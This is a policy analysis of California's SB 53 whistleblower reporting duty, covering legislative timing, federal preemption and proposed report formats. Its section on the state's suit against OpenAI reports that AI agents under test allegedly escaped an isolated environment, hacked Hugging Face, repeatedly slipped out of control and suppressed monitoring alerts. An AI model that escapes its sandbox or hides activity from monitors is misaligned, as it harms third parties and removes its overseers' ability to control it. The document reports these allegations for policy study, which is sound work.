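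The new Legislature begins its two-year session on 7 December 2026 and returns from its holiday recess on 4 January. Its deadline for introducing bills usually falls in the second half of February, so legislators have about seven weeks to turn the annual report into a bill. After that, they can still rewrite a bill already under consideration, as Senator Wiener did with SB 53 in July 2025. The houses normally finish the year's work in mid-September, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto the bills they have passed.

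Most new California laws take effect on the first 1 January after enactment. A law prompted by the first annual report would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, the day the second report is due. Any effect on developers could first appear in the third report.

The annual report will also compete for legislators' attention with the OES summary of critical safety incidents and the Department of Technology's recommendations on the Act's definitions, which are due on the same day. Only the department has to propose changes to the law. A committee that held one hearing on all three documents would probably start with the department's proposals, and could use the Attorney General's figures to support or question them.

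### The suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

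The complaint's caption cites two laws, both much older than SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The other, a Civil Code section, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it puts anyone with a computer on the internet at risk.

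Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs of the complaint cite SB 53, and the main press accounts of the suit don't mention it. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a practice that breaks another statute counts as unlawful. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published frontier AI framework, breaking them would violate SB 53, but breaking an unpublished policy would not.

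The remedies may explain why the office relied on older laws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, though they can be larger per violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count differently, perhaps by the number of users misled, and reach a much larger sum. Still, the state seems mainly to want a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

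### Where the state's evidence came from

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these incidents and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

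The office also used subpoenas, legally binding demands for information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates a subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK says October. Both may be right, because the complaint refers to more than one. The state says the replies contained little beyond public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding the full list of incidents.

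Other evidence was already public. According to the Associated Press, the state cites two OpenAI publications, one on agents that suppressed monitoring alerts and one on the growing difficulty of supervising more capable models. The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The opening paragraphs of the complaint don't cite a confidential source, but there may still have been one. An employee could have told the state what to ask in a subpoena, and an office protecting the whistleblower would be unlikely to say so in the complaint.

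A whistleblower could also still come forward because of the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to contact it through its website. If a covered employee responded by describing a danger or violation that SB 53 covers, and the office reviewed the response before the first annual report, that disclosure would add to the number reported to lawmakers.

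OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

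Four nonprofits had made a broader claim four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX entities as defendants and draws on press reports of AI agents acting without human control. OpenAI's point that the problem is industry-wide would help the plaintiffs more than it helps OpenAI, although the plaintiffs still have to prove it.

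### How a lawsuit exposes a gap

The suit has already revealed a gap in what developers must report. California learned of the 80 losses of control because the Attorney General investigated, not because SB 53 required OpenAI to report each one. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one only if it hurts someone or the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 may meet neither condition. A legislator could cite the complaint in proposing that developers report every loss of control.

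If a judge rejects the nuisance theory, the office can tell the Legislature that it needs a new power, but if a judge accepts it, companies can argue that existing law is enough. A ruling may not come soon, but the social media suits show that legislators can act on allegations alone. At a conference in September, Bonta agreed that any action he took could fuel legislation, according to TheWrap. He also supported the idea of a kill switch for AI systems.

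After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting "unlawful or harmful conduct", according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law protects reports about such a broad range of conduct.

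### What the annual report would have added in 2026

The events of 2026 can serve as test cases for the annual report before it exists. Each case below assumes that a covered employee told the Attorney General what they knew, though nobody has publicly claimed to have done so.

The state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Evading the developer's control is one of the behaviors in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so a security engineer who saw those signs could have reported a danger if they also had reasonable cause to believe that the possible harm reached the definition's high threshold. TheWrap reports that the incident did no serious damage, so that belief would have depended on what the agents might do next.

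A misleading statement would have been easier to report. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests. An employee who knew that the monitoring didn't work could have disclosed that the company was misleading the public about how it managed catastrophic risk. The Attorney General's office could hardly have left that disclosure out of its count if it had reviewed it in time.

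The annual report would then have counted the disclosure as one more in its total, more than five months after OpenAI announced the incident. The disclosure could have been far more valuable than that count, because if it had arrived in June, the Attorney General's office could have asked OpenAI about its test environment before July.

If an employee had sent the Attorney General a list of all 80 losses of control, the office would probably have counted it as one disclosure, the same as a disclosure about a single missing document. The number 80 would have appeared in its report only if the office had chosen to describe the disclosure. The incidents wouldn't necessarily appear in the OES summary either, so both could be accurate and still omit the most alarming figure of the year.

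The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compares what AI companies promise with what they publish, accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance.

The Midas Project's allegations in September were more specific. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier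 for any of them.

OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The company calls that policy the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control.

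Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private or never assigned them, but an insider could have revealed which was true. The first would be a failure to publish, and the second would mean OpenAI had ignored its framework. A covered employee could disclose either violation, so this case best fits SB 53. The summary might also have helped if it had given the subject of the disclosure. A company would find it harder to dismiss an official statement that insiders had made the same kind of allegation than to dismiss a watchdog's reading of its documents.

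**Public warnings by laboratory staff.** The annual report doesn't count statements made directly to the public, such as the social media posts by Anthropic employees that TheWrap mentions and the warning by OpenAI employees. Sending the same words to the Attorney General might not have changed this, because a general warning about the pace of AI doesn't identify a specific danger or a broken rule. The state still used the OpenAI employees' warning by quoting it in its complaint.

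| Event | Would a covered employee's disclosure count? | How the public found out | What the annual report could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Probably, as a misleading statement | OpenAI's announcement in July | One more disclosure in the total |
| More than 80 losses of control | Probably, if tied to a danger or violation | The state's complaint in November | One more disclosure, and the figure only if the office described it |
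| Missing risk tiers | Yes | A watchdog's analysis | Support from insiders, if the report gave subjects |
| General warnings by staff | Probably not | The staff's own statements | Nothing |

### What moved California before

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the working group's report. Yearly totals of whistleblower disclosures played no part, because nobody was compiling them.

Harm to children led legislators to act. In 2025, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). He then supported AB 1064, a bill to keep many companion chatbots away from minors. The bill's opening findings cited recent suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*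 Legislators passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

A death that a family has described in public gives legislators a reason they can explain in a sentence. This kind of evidence got AB 1064 through both houses, but it didn't persuade the governor. Supporters then turned to the voters. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes the California Kids AI Safety Act, a ballot initiative that combined proposals the Legislature or governor had rejected and was then expected to qualify for the November 2026 election. The pressure for new AI rules in 2026 therefore began largely with harm to children, well before the Hugging Face incident.

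That incident came too late in the year for an ordinary bill, because the state constitution required the Legislature to pass most bills by 31 August 2026, less than six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The session that starts in December is the first with time for hearings on autonomous agents, and its members will already have the complaint when the annual report arrives.

### Evidence for later laws, or an upper limit?

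Supporters of SB 53 present it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and letting government bodies check their claims. The report says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

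Some of these writers have a stake in the argument. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the state report that first set out the approach, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at OES, and one of the advisers works at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving, and their knowledge of the law is an advantage, but their argument isn't an outside assessment.

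The opposite fear is that transparency becomes the most that companies have to accept. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The companies' published frameworks then define both what they must do and what employees can report them for breaking. If few employees report violations, a company can tell legislators that the law is working and that stricter rules would be premature. An annual report with no disclosures would support that argument, even though it would be a poor guide to how often developers break the law.

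California legislators may ask for strong evidence before they add to the AI industry's costs, because they depend on the revenue it brings the state. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this investment helped turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus.

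California can still go beyond transparency requirements, because SB 53 left the state's older laws in place, and the Attorney General has used them to demand changes to OpenAI's testing. But an empty annual report could weaken the political case for stricter rules, depending on the year. In early 2027, few legislators would take an empty report as proof of safety, because it would come out alongside a lawsuit about 80 losses of control. After a year with no public incident, an empty report could be the only new official evidence from insiders, and it would be much more useful to opponents of stricter rules.

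The Carnegie approach also depends on government checking what it is told, and counting allegations does not verify them. Unless the annual report says which disclosures the office confirmed, it can contribute to the "trust" part of the approach but not the "verify" part.

### Could federal law end the duty?

Congress could end the annual report by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, SB 53. In 2025 it came close to passing a broader measure, a 10-year ban on states enforcing any law that regulates AI. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban, and Congress dropped it that July. In November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

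In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. In November 2026 the Carnegie paper still treated SB 53 as a law in force that California had to implement, and it treated federal policy on the same questions as unsettled. At TheWrap's conference Bonta complained that Congress wasn't willing to pass laws that protect people from AI. Members of Congress had introduced two strict bills, one to ban superintelligence and one to require a kill switch, but neither had become law.

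A federal law would probably affect the annual report in one of three ways:

- If it overrode the whole Act, the Attorney General would no longer have to produce the report. The protections for whistleblowers are in the Labor Code and might survive, so employees could still make disclosures that nobody had to summarize.
- If it overrode only the rules for developers, the duty to report would remain, but employees would have no violations of those rules left to disclose. The annual report would cover dangers alone.
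- If it only stopped states from enforcing AI laws against companies, the duty might survive intact, since writing a report to the Legislature doesn't enforce anything. The office would, however, lose its main reason to investigate what employees tell it.

SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if OES designates that rule under subdivisions (h) and (i) of section 22757.13. The federal rule must be at least roughly as strict as California's, but it doesn't have to require reports to the state. The OES summary could then shrink, because California might stop receiving the reports it is based on.

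The Attorney General's report would become more important in that case. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule and then breaks it violates SB 53, so a covered employee could disclose the breach to the state. California might then hear about some incidents only from employees. Mistaken disclosures could also become more common, if employees saw that their company had told OES nothing and didn't know it was reporting to the federal government.

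## What would make the report more informative?

The Attorney General could make the annual report much more useful without a change to SB 53. The statute sets minimum contents and lists what the office must leave out, but it doesn't forbid the office from including anything else. Only an amendment could force the Attorney General to add more, widen the group whose disclosures the office must summarize, or make developers supply their own figures.

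The first annual report will probably set the pattern for the rest. Ziosi and others argue in a Carnegie report that California's early choices in carrying out SB 53 will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. If the office changes its counting rules in the third year, lawmakers won't be able to compare that year with the first two.

No one appears to have proposed a format for the report. The closest proposal came in April 2025, when Bullock and Arnold urged the state's working group to recommend a dedicated hotline or office, with procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on whistleblowers' disclosures. An office that followed such procedures would already have most of the figures needed for a fuller report.

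### Changes the Attorney General can make now

The easiest improvement is to state the total number of disclosures, even when it is zero. A zero wouldn't identify anyone, and without it lawmakers couldn't tell a year with no disclosures from one in which the office withheld almost everything. Some readers will take a zero as proof that developers obey the law. The office can explain that most violations probably never lead to a disclosure, but people will quote the number more often than the explanation.

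The office could also report how many disclosures await review. A total of two might mean that two employees came forward, or that twenty did and staff had reviewed two of the disclosures. Publishing a backlog would embarrass the office but might help it get more staff.

The report could explain its counting method in a paragraph without harming sources. In the earlier example, twelve invented concerns produced a count of one or three, depending on the rules, so readers need to know whom the office treats as a covered employee and whether a referred call counts as reviewed. If the office announced a narrow reading of "covered employee", a developer could cite it against someone who sued over retaliation. The office could reduce that risk by saying that its rule is only for counting.

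Grouping disclosures by the duty allegedly breached is harder, because small groups can reveal people's identities. The office could publish the total every year and the breakdown only every three years. At nine disclosures a year, each breakdown would cover 27. At the one a year estimated earlier, it would cover about three, so lawmakers would learn very little after a three-year wait.

For a lawmaker deciding whether a rule needs changing, the outcomes of disclosures matter most. The office could say how many disclosures it had closed, referred to another agency or was still investigating, and could update the outcomes for earlier years. Tracking a handful of cases is little work for a team of eight. The greater drawback is that a developer might guess from these figures that it was under investigation and prepare for questions.

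The office could offer legislators a confidential briefing on details that can't safely go on a website. Like testimony, a briefing would fall outside SB 53's exclusions. The state constitution requires legislative committees to meet in public, with exceptions for matters such as personnel and litigation, so the office would probably have to brief members individually or a few at a time. Briefing them orally, without handing over documents, would leave less material that could leak. But developers would reasonably worry about trade secrets, and a legislator who learned something alarming couldn't easily use it in a public debate.

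### A model for a year with nine disclosures

The example below uses the invented year from the discussion of privacy. Suppose that the office had received 12 disclosures by its cut-off date and had reviewed nine of them. Four of the nine were about two skipped safety tests, one at Developer A and one at Developer B, and the office confirmed both violations. It closed a fifth, about a misleading statement, without finding a violation. It was still investigating two more, and had referred the last two, about dangers that broke no rule, to other agencies.

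> **Disclosures by covered employees of frontier developers, 2026**
>
> Between 1 January and 30 November 2026, the Attorney General's office received 12 disclosures from people who said they were covered employees, and it has reviewed nine. Of those nine, seven alleged a violation of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and two described a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The office has finished its work on five of the nine, and the other four are under investigation or with another agency. It confirmed two violations, at different developers, each of which had skipped a safety test that its own framework required. At least one disclosure described a danger that the office had no legal power to act on. The office counted each communication once, included those it referred elsewhere, and accepted people's descriptions of their jobs unless it had evidence against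 them. It withheld details that would identify a source. Most violations probably never lead to a disclosure, so these figures do not measure how often developers break the law. Legislators may ask the office for a confidential briefing.

This model text, with a web address and telephone number added, would fit on the single page that goes to every legislator. The table lists the facts the office could have used, including those the model text leaves out.

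| Fact | Can the office publish it? | What a legislator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nine disclosures reviewed, three waiting | Yes, because no employer can tell whether its own staff are among them | Insiders use the law, and the office has a backlog |
| Seven alleged violations, two dangers | Probably | Whether insiders see broken rules or gaps in the rules |
| Separate counts for each duty | No, because Developer B would recognize its unreported incident | Which duty causes the most trouble |
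| Counts for each developer | No | Which company to question |
| Five finished, four open | Yes | How quickly the office works |
| Two confirmed violations at different developers | Yes, because the office has already questioned both | More than one company breached the same duty |
| Three disclosures about one skipped test | No, because Developer A could look for three people on a small team | How strong the evidence was |
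| Two dangers referred to named agencies | Only as "at least one", without the agencies | The law may need a new power |
| Counting rules | Yes | Whether next year's total is comparable |

The split between violations and dangers is the hardest to judge. It would fail the state health agency's scoring method, but SB 53's own test is less strict. If only one developer had a model that could have prompted the two warnings, the office should drop the split.

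The line about confirmed violations is the most valuable. It is also safer than it looks, because the investigation will already have alerted both companies. The office can therefore say more about finished cases than about those it has barely begun.

### Counting more people

In November 2026, an expert panel that Governor Newsom convened recommended protecting contractors and former employees as whistleblowers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel's four members include Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation.

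The annual report would automatically cover contractors' disclosures if legislators protected contractors by adding them to the definition of "covered employee." If legislators protected them in a separate section of the Labor Code instead, the Attorney General wouldn't have to count those disclosures.

In a passage quoted by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the state's earlier working group treated protection for contractors and third parties as an open question and warned that developers might need "additional reporting channels and legal frameworks". The San Francisco Public Press, however, reported that the group recommended such protection. The initiative replied to the group that the European directive already covers suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and evaluation providers, and that most of the companies concerned already comply with it. It added that wider coverage in Europe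 hasn't produced an overwhelming number of reports, citing a 2021 publication by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software.

Wider coverage could make each source harder to identify. In the nine-disclosure example, 120 covered employees each had an average 7.5% chance of being a source. If 240 contractors joined the group and made three disclosures, the figure would fall to 12 out of 360, or 3.3%. This works only if the office publishes a single total. If it listed one former employee's disclosure separately, readers could narrow the source to the few people who had recently left. Publishing totals under both the old and new definitions, to keep years comparable, would also expose the smaller group, because readers could subtract one total from the other.

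Outside evaluators may soon know as much as a company's own safety staff. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, then issued an executive order that contemplates placing state-approved verification organizations on site at frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. That pressure makes a confidential route to the state more useful, but LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers who make reports or take part in government investigations.

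The office could voluntarily mention disclosures from the developers' other employees, such as the marketing manager in the earlier example, but legislators would have to amend the reporting duty itself to require this. If they do, they should also extend the confidentiality exclusion to these employees.

### Adding the developers' own figures

Most concerns stay inside companies, so figures from internal channels would give lawmakers much more information. The earlier estimate implies that about 36 covered employees a year tell somebody about a reportable problem (1,000 × 6% × 60%). If a quarter of them used an official internal channel, roughly the share who went to an ethics or compliance department in one survey, developers would receive about nine disclosures a year, compared with about one for the Attorney General.

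Legislators could require large frontier developers to send the Attorney General the number of internal disclosures received, the number confirmed and the average time taken to respond. This would take little work, because the developers already have to compile internal disclosures for their directors every quarter. No one appears to have proposed adding these figures to the annual report.

Readers could easily misuse the totals. LawAI points out that an employee can use the internal channel on a good-faith belief, while protection for an outside disclosure requires reasonable cause for that belief. A company's total would therefore include weaker concerns than the state's total. Companies could also lower their numbers by making the channel unpleasant to use or by classifying safety complaints as personnel matters. Legislators would encourage both practices if they treated a high number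 as a bad sign.

A company could learn something about its competitors from the totals, though nothing new about its own staff. If only two large developers reported, each could subtract its own figure from the combined total to get the other's. It might be more useful to give the number of developers that received no internal disclosures, since a large company that receives none may have a channel that nobody trusts.

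### Comparing disclosures with incident reports

The Attorney General and OES could check their records against each other before writing their separate summaries. LawAI recommends that the two offices collaborate closely. SB 53 lets each of them forward files to "appropriate state agencies", so they could probably start doing this without an amendment. The legislature would have to amend the law to require the comparison.

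The first benefit is a check on developers. If an employee describes a critical safety incident that OES has never heard of, the developer may have broken its duty to report. But developers currently have 15 days to report, so an honest employee may complain before the deadline has passed. The November panel would cut the limit to 48 hours, which would make such mistakes less likely.

The comparison could also help the state estimate how many incidents neither office knows about. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose developers report 12 incidents to OES, employees disclose four to the Attorney General, and three appear in both sets. If the employees' four are a representative sample, OES hears about three-quarters of all incidents, so the estimated total is 12 ÷ ¾ = 16. The two offices together know of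 13, which leaves an estimated three that neither knows about.

The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If only two of the four matched, it would rise from 16 to 24. Employees also have less reason to disclose an incident that their company has already reported, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The state would need several years of records before the method was very useful.

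Sources face the most danger in the cases that matter most. Reporting that one disclosed incident was missing from OES's files would point to Developer B in the nine-disclosure example. The Attorney General's office should not publish that until it has confronted the company. A joint summary would also need the Attorney General's list of exclusions, because the list for OES doesn't mention employee confidentiality. Legislators would have to decide who may see which records, since OES must restrict developers' reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

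### Requiring a recommendation

SB 53 already requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on the Act's definitions, taking into account input from academics, industry and others, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. Legislators could similarly require the Attorney General to propose a change in the law each year or explain why none is needed.

Legislators have moved in the opposite direction before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, and that the final version replaced this power with the department's advice. Companies may object to letting the official who sues them also propose the rules, although the Attorney General can already sponsor bills.

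A recommendation can also expose a source. If the office had reviewed one disclosure and then recommended a rule on a particular kind of test, developers would know what the disclosure was about. The office could wait until a second case or a public incident supported the same proposal. It would be simpler to require the Department of Technology to consider the Attorney General's figures, but the department's report and the Attorney General's are both due on 1 January, so the department would have to use the previous year's figures unless the deadlines changed.

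### Who would carry an amendment

No California bill from 2026 appears to address the Attorney General's reporting duty. The AI laws that Newsom signed in September covered subjects such as children's chatbots, automated decisions about workers and auditing, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, but those quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* concerned monitoring models during training and strengthening cybersecurity.

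Senator Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53, and he has since won a seat in Congress, so another legislator would have to sponsor an amendment. Conditions are favorable because the speaker of the Assembly calls AI safety rules a top priority and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, as Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A two-thirds vote lets legislators pass an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately. Contractors' disclosures could then appear in the second annual report instead of the third.

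The whistleblower proposal may still struggle for attention. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) leads with emergency shutdowns, mandatory standards and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but didn't mention whistleblowers in that pledge. In 2025 legislators dropped contractors from SB 53 to placate opponents. Companies fighting a shutdown power in 2027 might ask for the same concession, or might be too busy with that fight to pursue it.
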